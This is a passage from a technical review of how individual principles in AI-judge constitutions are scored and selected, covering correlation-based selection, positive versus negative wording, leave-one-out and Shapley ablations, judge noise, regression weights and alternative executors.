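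The instruction to choose "the better answer" is a useful baseline because it is close to what a default judge would be asked. On the helpfulness data, it predicted people's choices better than every specific principle did, and it beat the average principle by ten points. This may not hold for the other conversations. If the three caregiving principles were the top three overall, the general instruction scored at most 62.2% across all the data, and so at most about 59% on the harmlessness and general conversations combined. Kyrychenko and colleagues do not report a score for the judge with no principle.

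### Sampling error and the judge's own preferences

A score near 60% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way across all 1,800 conversations, and about 3.9 points across the 600 for a single objective. The first and third principles overall are 0.3 points apart, or about five conversations. The judge applied both principles to the same conversations, so the gap can come only from those where its choices differed. Even if they differed on just 36 conversations, or 2%, a gap of five or six could easily arise by chance.

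The range of scores is too wide to be luck. If all 185 principles had a true score of 57.8%, and their errors were independent, the observed scores would run from about 54.6% to 61.0%. The actual range was 51.1% to 62.5%, so some principles match people's choices better than others. The lowest three are well below average, and close enough to 50% that they may do no better than a coin flip across all conversations. But a score across all conversations is very weak evidence of how well the principle on medical advice works when a user asks for medical advice.

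The judge's ability to follow a principle is a bigger problem than sampling error. Kyrychenko and colleagues tested this ability in Llama-3-8B by writing 50 examples for ten principles, each with one response that fitted the principle and one that did not. They showed each example in both orders, and the judge picked the intended response in 90.0% of the 100 prompts. They then paired each question with the nine principles it was not written for, and the judge still picked the intended response in 77.1% of these 900 additional prompts.

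The judge was therefore 40 points above chance with the right principle and 27 points above chance with a wrong one. The researchers think this is because most of the principles also applied to questions written for other principles. This may well be true, since a principle about respect, for instance, would apply to many questions. But the judge might also have preferred the intended responses without any principle, because people who write a good and a bad example tend to make the good one better in several ways. Running the same 50 examples with no principle would help separate the two explanations, as would using examples in which the principle favours the response the judge would normally reject.

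The real conversations are a harder case because nobody chose them to fit the principles. A principle could score high on them just by interfering less than the others with the judge's ordinary preferences.

### Positive and negative wording

The finding about wording is probably the most directly useful to someone writing a constitution. Two of the researchers labelled each principle as positive (what a response should contain) or negative (what it should avoid), and as describing either a lasting trait, such as being reliable, or a specific behaviour, such as not giving advice. In a logistic regression, the odds of matching the human choice were 1.27 times as high for positive wording as for negative (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32), and 0.95 times as high for traits as for behaviours (0.91 to 0.98).

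The paper describes the first result as positive principles being "27% more likely" to match human preferences. That confuses odds with probability. If $p$ is the probability of a match, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and an odds ratio multiplies the odds. Starting from a probability of 55%:

$$\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 1.22, \qquad 1.22 \times 1.27 = 1.55, \qquad \frac{1.55}{1 + 1.55} = 0.61.$$

The probability rises from 55% to about 61%, an increase of six percentage points, or 11% in relative terms. A 27% relative increase would have brought it to 70%. For traits, an odds ratio of 0.95 lowers a score of 58% by only about one percentage point.

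The difference in average scores is probably less than six points. The regression gives each conversation its own baseline, because nearly every principle leads to the human choice on some pairs and nearly every principle fails on others. Wording matters less on both kinds of pair than on a typical one, so the average effect over all conversations is smaller than the odds ratio suggests.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about wording than it appears. The paper gives "most reliable" and "least unreliable" as its example, but the researchers compared positive principles with negative ones about other subjects, rather than writing each principle both ways. Many of the negative principles concern caution, such as avoiding medical advice or offence, while most of the survey items are positive and concern helping the user. The difference may only reflect people's preference for helpful answers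 over cautious ones.

A better test would use pairs of principles that differ only in wording. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes such pairs for surveys of people. It treats "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" as logically equivalent, but people may respond to them differently. A researcher could give the same pairs to an AI judge and see whether the positively worded version still scores higher.

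### Choosing principles by their correlations

A list of the highest scorers would contain a lot of repetition, as the three caregiving principles show. Kyrychenko and colleagues therefore borrowed two methods from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, where researchers often need to shorten a long questionnaire. In this case the principles play the part of the questions, and the conversations play the part of the people who answer them. The selection has five steps:

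1. The researchers build a table with a row for each conversation and a column for each principle. A cell contains 1 if the judge's choice matched the human label, and 0 if it did not.
2. They calculate how strongly each pair of columns is correlated. Two principles have a high correlation if they tend to be right and wrong on the same conversations.
3. Unique Variable Analysis finds principles that are so closely related that they are practically duplicates, and removes the surplus ones.
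4. Exploratory Graph Analysis draws a network in which the principles are points and the correlations are the links between them. It then looks for groups, called factors, whose members have stronger links to one another than to the rest.
5. The researchers repeat the analysis on 500 resampled versions of the data. They keep a principle if it has a stability above 0.9, meaning that it nearly always lands in the same factor, and a loading above 0.25, meaning that it has reasonably strong links within the network.

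The method can also work without human labels. In that case a cell contains 1 if the judge picked the first response and 0 if it picked the second. To see why this gives nearly the same network, write $x_{ij} = +1$ if the judge picks response A on conversation $i$ under principle $j$, and $-1$ if it picks B. Write the human label $y_i$ in the same way. The product $m_{ij} = x_{ij}y_i$ is then $+1$ when the judge matches the human and $-1$ when it does not. For any two principles $j$ and $k$,

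$$m_{ij}\,m_{ik} = x_{ij}\,x_{ik}\,y_i^2 = x_{ij}\,x_{ik},$$

because $y_i^2$ is always 1. If two principles pick the same response, they are both right or both wrong, whichever response the person preferred. The label therefore cancels out.

The two versions differ because a correlation adjusts for each column's average, which depends on the labels, but the difference is small at these levels of accuracy. For example, if two principles pick the same response on 90% of conversations and each picks A half the time, their correlation is 0.80 without labels. With labels, it is 0.79 if both principles are 58% accurate.

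But a method that does not need human labels cannot show what people want. If all of a principle's choices were reversed, its correlations would change sign but keep their size, and it would probably pass the same tests. When applied to all 185 principles, the method kept 14, including one about giving the user power to make other people do what the user wants and one about taking risks that make life exciting. Eleven of the 14 belong to two of the six factors, and none belongs to the factor that agrees best with human choices. The method selected distinct and stable principles, which is useful for shortening a list that somebody has already approved. Kyrychenko and colleagues used it this way to cut Anthropic's 58 principles to 15 for training a model.

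### Six factors or six sources?

The researchers interpret the six factors as themes and compare how well each agrees with human choices. Their appendix suggests that the factors can be described more simply, since they mostly group the principles by source.

| Factor, as the researchers named it | Main source | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| F1: Harm minimisation, reliability, balance | Public proposals | 1.58 |
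| F2: Nuance, respect, general human values | Broad values and Jigsaw | 1.70 |
| F3: Human safety and existential risk | "Good for Humanity" rules | 1.63 |
| F4: Diverse principles | Survey items on values | 1.81 |
| F5: AI neutrality, caution, cultural sensitivity | Anthropic's constitution | 1.39 |
| F6: Ethics, freedoms, rights | Anthropic's constitution | 1.86 |

F1 contains public proposals about honesty, free speech, financial advice and accessibility for disabled people. It includes one proposal that puts individual liberty before collective welfare and another that does the reverse. The proposals' source seems to matter more than their subject. Some exceptions also fit this pattern. Three of Anthropic's principles are in F1 or F3 instead of F5 or F6, but each has an identical or nearly identical copy from the source that dominates its factor.

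Similar phrasing within a source might explain this. The survey items often begin with "helps the user" or "ensures the user", and the judge may have responded to these words more than to the rest of the principle. How the researchers ran the judge could also have contributed. If they processed one source at a time and shuffled the responses anew for each, a judge that favored the first position would have made the same errors throughout a source. The paper does not test either explanation.

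The odds ratios in the table compare each factor with random guessing on a typical conversation under the regression, so they can overstate average agreement. The ratio of 1.86 for F6 principles converts to matching people on 65% of conversations, which can't be their average because the best single principle scored 62.5%. The framing result also describes a typical conversation. If the framing effect is inflated to a similar degree, the difference in average scores is nearer four points than six.

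Kyrychenko and colleagues conclude that principles about ethics and rights (F6) guide a judge towards people's choices better than principles about neutrality and caution (F5). Both groups come mainly from Anthropic's constitution, so their source cannot explain the gap. Wording might explain it, because most F6 principles are framed positively and most F5 principles negatively. The results for framing and for factors may therefore reflect the same difference. F6 also has no clear lead over the survey items (F4), since their confidence intervals largely overlap (1.68 to 2.07 for F6 and 1.65 to 1.98 for F4).

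### A later test with a newer judge

Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024, and another judge might produce a different ranking. Clifford and colleagues found that two judge models agreed on only 73.0% of their votes when applying the same principles. The *Feedback Forensics* toolkit provides a later test that is similar but not a replication. Findeis and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-Flash to apply 40 ready-made traits to about 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, about 10,000 from MultiPref (which has both expert and non-expert labels) and about 8,000 from PRISM. The judge could mark a trait as not applicable. The table converts their kappa values to accuracy, with coverage in brackets.

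| Choose the response that... | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 68% (96%) | 58% (96%) | 64% (94%) |
| is more factually correct | 76% (14%) | 68% (30%) | 76% (26%) |
| is more polite | 71% (34%) | 51% (42%) | 63% (58%) |
| includes more ethical considerations | 66% (27%) | 49% (19%) | 64% (48%) |
| contains less harmful information | 67% (6%) | 34% (6%) | 69% (12%) |
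| refuses to answer | 59% (5%) | 13% (7%) | 34% (16%) |

Preferring the longer answer matched people's choices 58% to 68% of the time, depending on the dataset, while the best of the 185 principles matched them 62.5% of the time. Verbosity applies to nearly every pair, so its accuracy can be compared with a forced-choice score, but only roughly, because the conversations and judges differ. Kyrychenko and colleagues did not control for length, so a principle that nudged the judge towards longer answers could have scored well for that reason alone.

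The newer results partly support the low scores for caution. Chatbot Arena users nearly always preferred the response that did not refuse, and PRISM users usually did. But the traits about ethics and harm did well on MultiPref and PRISM, while on Chatbot Arena one scored no better than chance and the other well below it. A single score averaged over several datasets, like the 57.8% in the earlier study, would hide this kind of reversal.

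The factual correctness principle agreed with human choices on 76% of the PRISM pairs where it was relevant, but it was relevant to only 26% of pairs. Under forced choice, with a coin flip deciding the other pairs, it would have scored about 57%, slightly below the average score of the 185 principles.

Findeis and colleagues also checked the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, against human labels. Two of the researchers labelled ten traits on 101 pairs from Chatbot Arena without seeing the judge's votes. Where the humans and the judge both treated a trait as relevant, they picked the same response 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. The two researchers agreed with each other on 90% of the pairs where both considered factual correctness relevant. Factual correctness predicts people's choices better than any other trait in the table, but the judge was less reliable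 on it than on the other nine traits checked. When asked which response was more factually correct, the judge may sometimes have picked the one it rated better overall.

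## What does removing one clause from a constitution show?

The scores described so far come from applying each clause separately. An ablation instead directly measures what a clause adds to a list that contains many others. The judge labels the same pairs with the full constitution and again without the clause. The judge has the same default preferences in both runs, so the clause gets no credit for choices the judge would have made without it.

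### Removing, adding and averaging

Let $C$ be a constitution with $K$ clauses, and let $v(S)$ be the reconstruction accuracy when the judge reads only the clauses in the set $S$. With no clauses at all, $v(\varnothing)$ is the accuracy of the default judge. Leave-one-out scoring removes clause $k$ from the full list, and add-one-in scoring adds it to an empty one:

$$\text{leave-one-out}_k = v(C) - v(C \setminus \{k\}), \qquad \text{add-one-in}_k = v(\{k\}) - v(\varnothing).$$

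The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, covers everything between these extremes. Imagine building the constitution one clause at a time in a random order and noting how much accuracy changes when clause $k$ joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

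The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the clauses in $S$ come before $k$. The values of all the clauses add up to $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$, the constitution's total gain over the default judge, which can be negative. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o agreed with human labels about four points less often with a constitution than without one, so the Shapley values of that constitution's clauses would sum to about minus four.

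The cost differs enormously. With 75 clauses and 1,000 pairs, and one judge call per pair:

| Method | Constitutions to test | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 76 | 76,000 |
| Add-one-in | 76 | 76,000 |
| Shapley, exact | $2^{75}$, or about $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ | about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Shapley, estimated from 100 random orders | about 7,400 | about 7.4 million |

Computing exact Shapley values is therefore infeasible for a constitution of this length, so researchers have to estimate them by sampling. Showing every pair in both orders to cancel out position bias doubles all of these figures.

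### Flipped labels and agreement

Suppose removing a clause changes 80 of 1,000 labels, 45 from the response people chose to the other one and 35 the other way. The flip rate, or the share of labels that change, is 8%, but agreement with people falls by only one percentage point because most of the changes cancel out. The change in agreement can never be larger than the flip rate.

A one-point change in agreement could also easily be due to chance. If each of the 80 flips were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 45 to 35 would occur about 31% of the time. The split would have to be at least 50 to 30, a two-point change, to pass the usual 5% test. If a researcher tested 75 clauses that each flipped 80 labels but had no real effect on agreement, two or three would probably still pass by chance.

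It also helps to look at which labels flipped. If a clause about privacy is working as intended, removing it should mostly flip labels on pairs where privacy is at stake, and flip them toward the response that protects privacy less. If the flips are spread evenly across subjects, something else probably caused them.

### How many labels flip anyway?

An AI judge does not always give the same answer to the same prompt, so some labels will differ between two runs even if nobody changes the constitution. A researcher who doesn't measure this variation will attribute it to the removed clause. Running the unchanged prompt twice gives the noise floor, which is the flip rate to expect from removing a clause that does nothing.

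This floor can be high. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, audited rubrics (sets of written criteria) from several sources. They had DeepSeek-V3 judge the same 500 pairs five times with each rubric, at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the output. The five verdicts were not unanimous on 13.9% to 37.8% of pairs, depending on the rubric's source. The 37.8% figure is for principles from inverse constitutional AI, and their rate varied by dataset, from 8.5% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data to 58.9% on UltraFeedback.

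An ablation compares two runs, not five, so these figures need converting. If the judge picks response A with probability $p$, and $q = p(1-p)$, two runs differ with probability $2q$, while five runs fail to be unanimous with probability $5q(1-q)$. The ratio is

$$\frac{2q}{5q(1-q)} = \frac{2}{5(1-q)},$$

which lies between 0.40 and 0.53, because $q$ is at most one quarter. Two runs would therefore differ on about 6% to 7% of pairs with the steadiest rubrics and 15% to 20% with the least steady. The 8% flip rate in the example might be almost entirely noise.

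Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between a judge's repeated verdicts but does not remove it. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a judge graded medical answers three times at temperature zero, and its verdicts still split two to one on 5.3% of 206 grading criteria.

A majority vote over several runs is more reliable than a single run. If the judge picks the same response 90% of the time, two single runs differ on 18% of such pairs, but two majority votes of five runs differ on only 1.7%. Roy and colleagues use votes of five for this reason. This increases the number of calls needed for leave-one-out scoring from 76,000 to 380,000, and it doesn't help with pairs on which the judge is evenly divided, which might be the pairs that a clause could decide. Where the judge's probabilities are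 available, comparing them with and without the clause avoids this sampling noise.

Repeated runs cannot reveal another source of error, the exact text of the prompt, because that text is the same in every run. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi asked language models to choose between two flights. For one model, adding four invisible characters to the question raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more likely answer. Mohammadi picked this case to show that such reversals can happen, so it is not evidence of how common they are.

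Deleting a clause removes its content, but it also shortens the prompt and moves later clauses up, which may change their numbers. A fairer comparison would replace the clause with an irrelevant one of similar length and repeat the test with the clauses in different orders. The result also depends partly on how the clause is phrased. When Roy and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 apply five paraphrases of each criterion to the same pairs, the average rank correlation between the results was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the rubric's source.

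### Two copies of the same clause

A more basic flaw of leave-one-out scoring is that it can give useful clauses a score of zero, even with a perfectly consistent judge. Suppose a constitution contains two near-identical clauses about politeness. Agreement with people is 70% if the judge reads either or both of them, and 60% if it reads neither. Removing one clause leaves agreement at 70%, so leave-one-out gives each a score of $70 - 70 = 0$. A designer who deleted every clause with a score of zero would delete both, and agreement would fall by ten points.

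The Shapley value divides the ten points equally. In half of all orders a given copy comes before the other and raises agreement from 60% to 70%, and in the other half it comes second and adds nothing:

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(70 - 60) + \tfrac{1}{2}(70 - 70) = 5 \text{ points}.$$

Sampling is good enough here. With 100 random orders, the estimate would usually be within about one point of the true value.

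Conversely, one clause might define a term that another clause uses, so that neither has any effect alone. The table compares three cases in which a pair of clauses raises agreement by ten points in total. Each figure is the score of one clause in the pair.

| The two clauses... | Leave-one-out | Add-one-in | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| are near-identical | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| only work together | 10 | 0 | 5 |
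| work independently | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it is the same in all three rows even though the right decision differs. A designer could safely delete one clause in the first row but would lose all ten points by doing so in the second. Leave-one-out is the right score for deciding whether to delete a single clause, provided the designer measures again after each deletion, because once one copy in the first row is gone, the other scores ten. Mohammadi reports all three numbers for each piece of a prompt and finds that they can disagree. Removing a price or a travel time from the full flight question changed the answer by several times its Shapley value.

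The best evidence on redundancy is only an analogy, from work by Jiang and colleagues on dividing credit among language models that work on a task together. In their constructed example, three models give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points, so any one of them is enough. Leave-one-out gives each model zero, while the Shapley value gives each 14/3. Leave-one-out also did poorly in their experiment on 50 medical questions, where three models had separate tasks. Its ranking of the models had a correlation of only 0.575 with the ranking by exact Shapley values. In one case, the Shapley values were 3, 11 and 0, and the leave-one-out scores were 0, 8 and 0.

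Clauses in a constitution can overlap, as the three caregiving principles in the previous section show. Near-duplicates also make add-one-in scores misleading. If two near-duplicate clauses each score ten points when added alone, their scores sum to 20, but adding both gains only ten.

### The effect depends on how the judge uses the list

If the judge reads one randomly drawn clause for each comparison, as in the original method, it uses each clause in a list of 58 for about 1.7% of the labels. Without one of them, the judge labels those comparisons using other clauses, and a label changes only if the new clause leads to a different choice. If that happens a third of the time, about six labels in 1,000 change. The other labels stay the same, apart from noise.

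Random drawing also keeps a duplicate clause from masking the effect of removing its copy. Two copies among 58 clauses together determine about 3.4% of the labels, and removing one roughly halves that share. The researcher also doesn't need to rerun the judge for each ablation. With 1,000 pairs, applying every clause separately to every pair takes 58,000 calls, and averaging the results for any subset of clauses then gives that subset's expected result.

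If the judge reads the whole list of clauses at once, removing one may change any label, including labels on pairs unrelated to that clause. Every subset of clauses then requires a new run, which is why Shapley values take so much compute.

Scoring clauses under a fixed voting rule again takes little compute, because the votes on each clause don't depend on which other clauses are in the list. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found that for one such rule the Shapley value can be calculated without sampling. Their judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about a single output, and the output passes only if every answer is yes. If $m$ checks fail an output, each gets a Shapley value of $1/m$ for that failure, because when checks are added in random order, only the first failing check changes the result, and each of the $m$ is equally likely to be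 first. A check has a leave-one-out effect only when it is the only one that fails the output.

Asgari and colleagues added up these shares separately for flawed outputs, where failing is correct, and for good outputs, where it is a mistake. They used the scores to study what happens when Claude models revise a checklist without seeing human labels. The models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had contributed to failing a good output. The models had removed some of the checks for being too vague, so reading a check was a poor way to judge its effect.

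The voting rule can matter more than the checks. On a set of reports about the security of invented cloud systems, one checklist passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Allowing one "no" per report raised this to 69.4% with the same checks and answers. The voting rule also affects which checks matter. If one failed check is enough to reject a report, any further failed checks are redundant, as in the first row of the earlier table. If rejection takes two failed checks, neither check in a failed pair can reject the report alone, as in the second row.

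### Direct ablations are rare

Very few published studies seem to remove the clauses of a constitution one at a time and report the effect on preference labels. Findeis and colleagues, for example, removed steps of their algorithm but not single principles. The closest study is about checklists. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 22,985 checklist items by six methods, most of them for a set of 885 response pairs with human labels. Eight AI judges evaluated each pair ten times, five times in each order.

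For the smallest judge, the researchers also examined individual items. They called an item positive if removing it lowered agreement with people, and negative if removing it raised agreement. Many of the items that did not help agreement were still similar to items people had written for the same task. Furuhashi and colleagues suggest that the human evaluations may be inconsistent, in which case a negative score does not prove that an item is bad. The results are also weak evidence about constitutions, because GPT-4o wrote each checklist for a single prompt, with items such as whether the response gives the height of Mount Everest as 8,849 metres. No item had to work across thousands of different conversations.

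Other researchers have changed many criteria at once. Roy and colleagues compared two ways of choosing 20 criteria from the same pool. The first favoured criteria that often distinguished the two responses, and the second also required that they usually score the response people preferred higher. Adding this requirement raised the judge's average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that CalibratedRubric, a filter that drops items on which different AI judges disagree, also raised agreement with human labels. Neither result shows which of the removed criteria had made the judgments worse.

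The gain of 3.6 points gives a rough idea of how small the effect of one clause may be. If half of the 20 criteria changed, each replacement added 0.36 points on average. At a flip rate of 8%, an effect of that size would need about 24,000 pairs to pass the 5% test, so a leave-one-out study of 75 clauses would take 1.8 million judge calls. A few clauses may have much larger effects, but a study with 1,000 pairs would miss most of the others.

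### Regression weights as a substitute

A cheaper approach is to score every response on a fixed list of features and let a regression decide how much each one matters. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, used 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, readability and bias, and also considered the length of the response. A language model gives each response a score $r_c$ on each feature $c$, and the researchers rescale the scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then fit

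$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_c \lambda_c\,\bigl[r_c(y_1) - r_c(y_2)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

to human choices, with 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets. The weight $\lambda_c$ measures how much feature $c$ matters when the other features are equal. This differs from the method of Movva and colleagues, who fitted a separate regression for each feature and controlled only for length.

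On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with GPT-3.5 scoring the features, the largest weights were 0.246 for helpfulness, 0.235 for sufficient detail and 0.187 for factuality. A response that is one standard deviation more helpful than an otherwise equal one has a predicted 56% chance of being preferred. With Flan-T5-XL, a smaller model, the largest weight was 0.420, for a feature about failing to consider context. Good answers get high values on this feature in the paper's examples, so its scale is apparently reversed. This feature is not in the top three for GPT-3.5, but detail and factuality are in the top three for both models. A weight therefore depends on the model that scores the feature as well as on people's preferences.

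The weighted features also worked as a preference model. Go and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 responses. With Flan-T5-XL's features, Claude 2 preferred the chosen response to a randomly picked one 74% of the time, compared with 59% for an ordinary preference model built on Flan-T5-XL. Claude stood in for human evaluators, so it is less certain that people would agree.

Regression cannot separate the effects of duplicate features. If two features always have the same value, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction, and the data do not determine how that sum is divided between them. A common penalty on squared weights splits it evenly, much as the Shapley value does, while a penalty on absolute weights may give all of it to one feature and zero to the other. A weight of zero can therefore mean that a feature is irrelevant or that another feature received the weight instead.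 Clifford and colleagues reduce this overlap by adding whichever principle most improves the result of a majority vote.

A criterion's weight in a fitted formula may also differ from the weight a judge gives it when reading it in a prompt. *JudgeProfile* (2026) fitted weights for 87 attributes to reference labels, kept the six with the largest weights, and compared a regression on those six with a written rubric for the judge. The regression was more accurate by 1.75, 2.80 and 2.62 percentage points with three judges. Both methods used the same attributes and training labels, so a large regression weight does not guarantee that a written clause about the same attribute will improve the judge's labels as much.

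## Does a clause keep its score with other clauses and other judge models?

A designer rarely uses a clause under the conditions that produced its score. An AI judge may have applied the clause alone, whereas the finished constitution may have 30 clauses and a newer model as judge. Clifford and colleagues tested in June 2026 how much this matters. They split labelling into three jobs. A discoverer reads labelled pairs and proposes principles. An annotator applies each principle separately to each pair and votes for A, B or neither. An executor then produces the final label.

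Most executors in the study combine the annotator's votes by some rule. An AI judge acting as executor receives the prompt, the two responses and the list of principles, but not the votes, and answers with a single letter. Coverage, accuracy and net contribution describe the annotator's votes, so they don't directly measure what this judge does.

The researchers used three datasets (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM), with 520 or 800 pairs for finding principles and 128 or 400 for testing. They ran the process on each dataset with six models (DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano), for 18 combinations of dataset and model. Each constitution had 30 principles.

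### Better principles, almost the same labels

If a clause's own score predicted its usefulness, a list of higher-scoring clauses should reproduce more labels. Clifford and colleagues could check this with ICAI+, their improved version of inverse constitutional AI. The original algorithm generates all its candidate principles before scoring them. ICAI+ tests each principle as it goes, on up to 100 pairs, and drops it early if it applies to very few pairs (under 2% or 4%) or its accuracy is below about 55%. It accepts a principle with an accuracy above about 65%.

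If a principle's accuracy falls between those two thresholds, a language model rewrites it. The model receives some pairs on which the principle failed and some on which it succeeded, and must add conditions that correct the failures without losing the successes. One of the resulting principles favours concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". The algorithm stops at 50 principles.

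The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's full results on test pairs. Each cell lists the original algorithm's result first and ICAI+'s second. The last two columns show reconstruction accuracy.

| Dataset | Coverage per principle | Accuracy per principle | AI judge | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 12% → 46% | 60% → 65% | 64.9% → 68.0% | 61.3% → 67.2% |
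| Chatbot Arena | 16% → 54% | 56% → 64% | 60.5% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 60.2% |
| PRISM | 21% → 50% | 63% → 58% | 68.2% → 67.8% | 63.5% → 66.6% |
| All | 17% → 50% | 60% → 62% | 64.5% → 65.5% | 60.7% → 64.6% |

Coverage tripled and accuracy rose slightly, but the AI judge reproduced only one percentage point more of the human labels. That gain has a margin of error of roughly 1.2 points, even treating the 18 combinations as independent, so there may be no real improvement. The mismatch is clearest on Chatbot Arena, where the principles got much better on both measures but the judge's accuracy did not change. On PRISM, the average principle became less accurate while the majority vote improved by three points.

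The majority vote gained more overall, and improved in 16 of the 18 combinations. Higher coverage probably explains this. With 30 principles at 17% coverage, the average pair receives about five votes, and many pairs must receive none, so their labels are guesses. At 50% coverage, the average pair receives about 15. An AI judge can fall back on its own preferences when no principle applies, so it had less to gain. Majority votes by ten rewritten principles also beat majority votes by ten that had only passed the filter, so the rewriting itself helped too.

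### An accurate clause can add nothing

A constitution can also fail to benefit from a good clause because another clause makes the same mistakes. In an invented example with 20 pairs and three clauses, the executor is a majority vote, with ties broken by a coin flip. The detail clause votes on all 20 pairs and gets 14 right. The specificity clause always picks the same response as the detail clause, so it makes the same six mistakes. The uncertainty clause favours the response that acknowledges uncertainty, and it applies to only ten pairs. It is right on the six that the other two get wrong, and wrong on four that they get right.

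The uncertainty clause looks much worse than the others when each is tested alone. Its accuracy is 60%, compared with 70% for the others, and its net contribution is +2, compared with +8.

| Constitution | Labels reproduced |
|---|---|
| Detail | 14 of 20 |
| Detail and specificity | 14 of 20 |
| Detail and uncertainty | 15 of 20, on average |
| All three | 14 of 20 |

With the detail and uncertainty clauses together, ten pairs end in a tie, which gives five correct labels on average, and the detail clause labels the other ten correctly. A ranking by net contribution would select detail and specificity instead. As the only clause in the list, the specificity clause raises accuracy by 20 points, from 50% to 70%. It adds nothing when the detail clause is already in the list, and it lowers accuracy by five points when the uncertainty clause is there too, because the two duplicates then outvote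 the uncertainty clause every time.

These values also depend on the executor. Under priority vote, which follows the most accurate clause that applies, the detail clause would determine the label for all 20 pairs and the uncertainty clause would have no effect.

To address this problem, Clifford and colleagues selected their principles with a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty list and, at each step, adds the principle that most improves the majority vote on the training pairs. In the example, it would add the detail clause (or its duplicate) and then the uncertainty clause. They compared this method with taking the top principles by net contribution. In one of the published net-contribution lists, five of the first ten principles favour concrete examples or specific details. The greedy list for the same data is more varied, with principles about measurements, formatting, numerical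 limits and metaphors.

However, the greedy lists did not reproduce more labels on new pairs. With the original algorithm's principles, greedy selection raised the majority vote's training accuracy from 66.8% to 70.5%, but its test accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 62.7% for ranking by net contribution. With ICAI+, the two methods' test accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Apparently, the principles that corrected one another's errors on the training pairs did not reliably do so on new pairs. Greedy selection is still worth using because its list is easier to read and about as accurate.

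Adding principles beyond 20 to 30 also improved the majority vote only slightly, and on Chatbot Arena it made the vote worse, because weaker principles began to outvote better ones.

Near-duplicates may be worth keeping. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a method that uses a language model to write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles and removes only exact duplicates. If several roles arrive at similar criteria, the repetition may show that the criterion matters, and merging the copies would reduce its weight. This argument is reasonable when the copies come from independent sources, but less convincing when one model has produced them all from similar prompts, as in inverse constitutional AI.

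### One list, five executors

Clifford and colleagues then kept the principles fixed and changed only the executor. Besides using the AI judge, the majority vote and the priority vote, they trained a decision tree, which checks a few principles' votes in sequence, and LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small trees. The table gives results on test pairs with 95% confidence intervals.

| Executor | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with AI judge, original | Agreement with AI judge, ICAI+ |
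|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 64.5 ± 2.0% | 65.5 ± 2.1% | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7 ± 1.9% | 64.6 ± 2.6% | 73.4 ± 4.2% | 78.4 ± 4.1% |
| LightGBM | 61.3 ± 2.2% | 64.6 ± 2.1% | 72.8 ± 4.9% | 76.5 ± 4.5% |
| Priority vote | 60.1 ± 2.0% | 62.5 ± 2.2% | 71.0 ± 4.2% | 75.2 ± 4.3% |
| Decision tree | 58.0 ± 3.0% | 62.3 ± 2.1% | 67.3 ± 6.0% | 74.8 ± 4.4% |

Labels can differ a lot even when their accuracy is similar. With the original principles, the AI judge was 3.8 points more accurate than the majority vote, but the two gave different labels on 26.6% of pairs. Exactly one of them matches the human label wherever they differ, so the judge alone must have matched it on 15.2% of all pairs and the majority vote alone on 11.4%. Models trained on the two sets of labels would therefore learn from opposite preferences on about a quarter of the pairs, even though both sets came from the same constitution.

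ICAI+ narrowed the accuracy gap between the executors, and the majority vote became nearly as accurate as the judge. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the judge's original lead came from using its own preferences to fill gaps in a weak list of principles. That part of the judge's accuracy should not count as evidence for the principles.

The decision trees did worst, and the paper gives a mathematical reason. A tree needs an enormous number of endpoints to copy a majority vote. Suppose there are 29 principles and all of them vote. An endpoint that answers A must have checked at least 15 votes for A, because otherwise the unchecked votes could still overturn the result. At most 14 votes remain unchecked, so the endpoint covers at most $2^{14}$ patterns of votes. Response A wins in half of all patterns, or $2^{28}$, and the tree needs at least

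$$\frac{2^{28}}{2^{14}} = 2^{14} = 16{,}384$$

endpoints for these alone. A priority vote needs only 59 endpoints in total. A tree small enough to read will therefore tend to resemble a priority vote, and with ICAI+ principles the two gave the same label on 95.5% of pairs. In such a tree, most clauses have little or no influence, whatever their accuracy.

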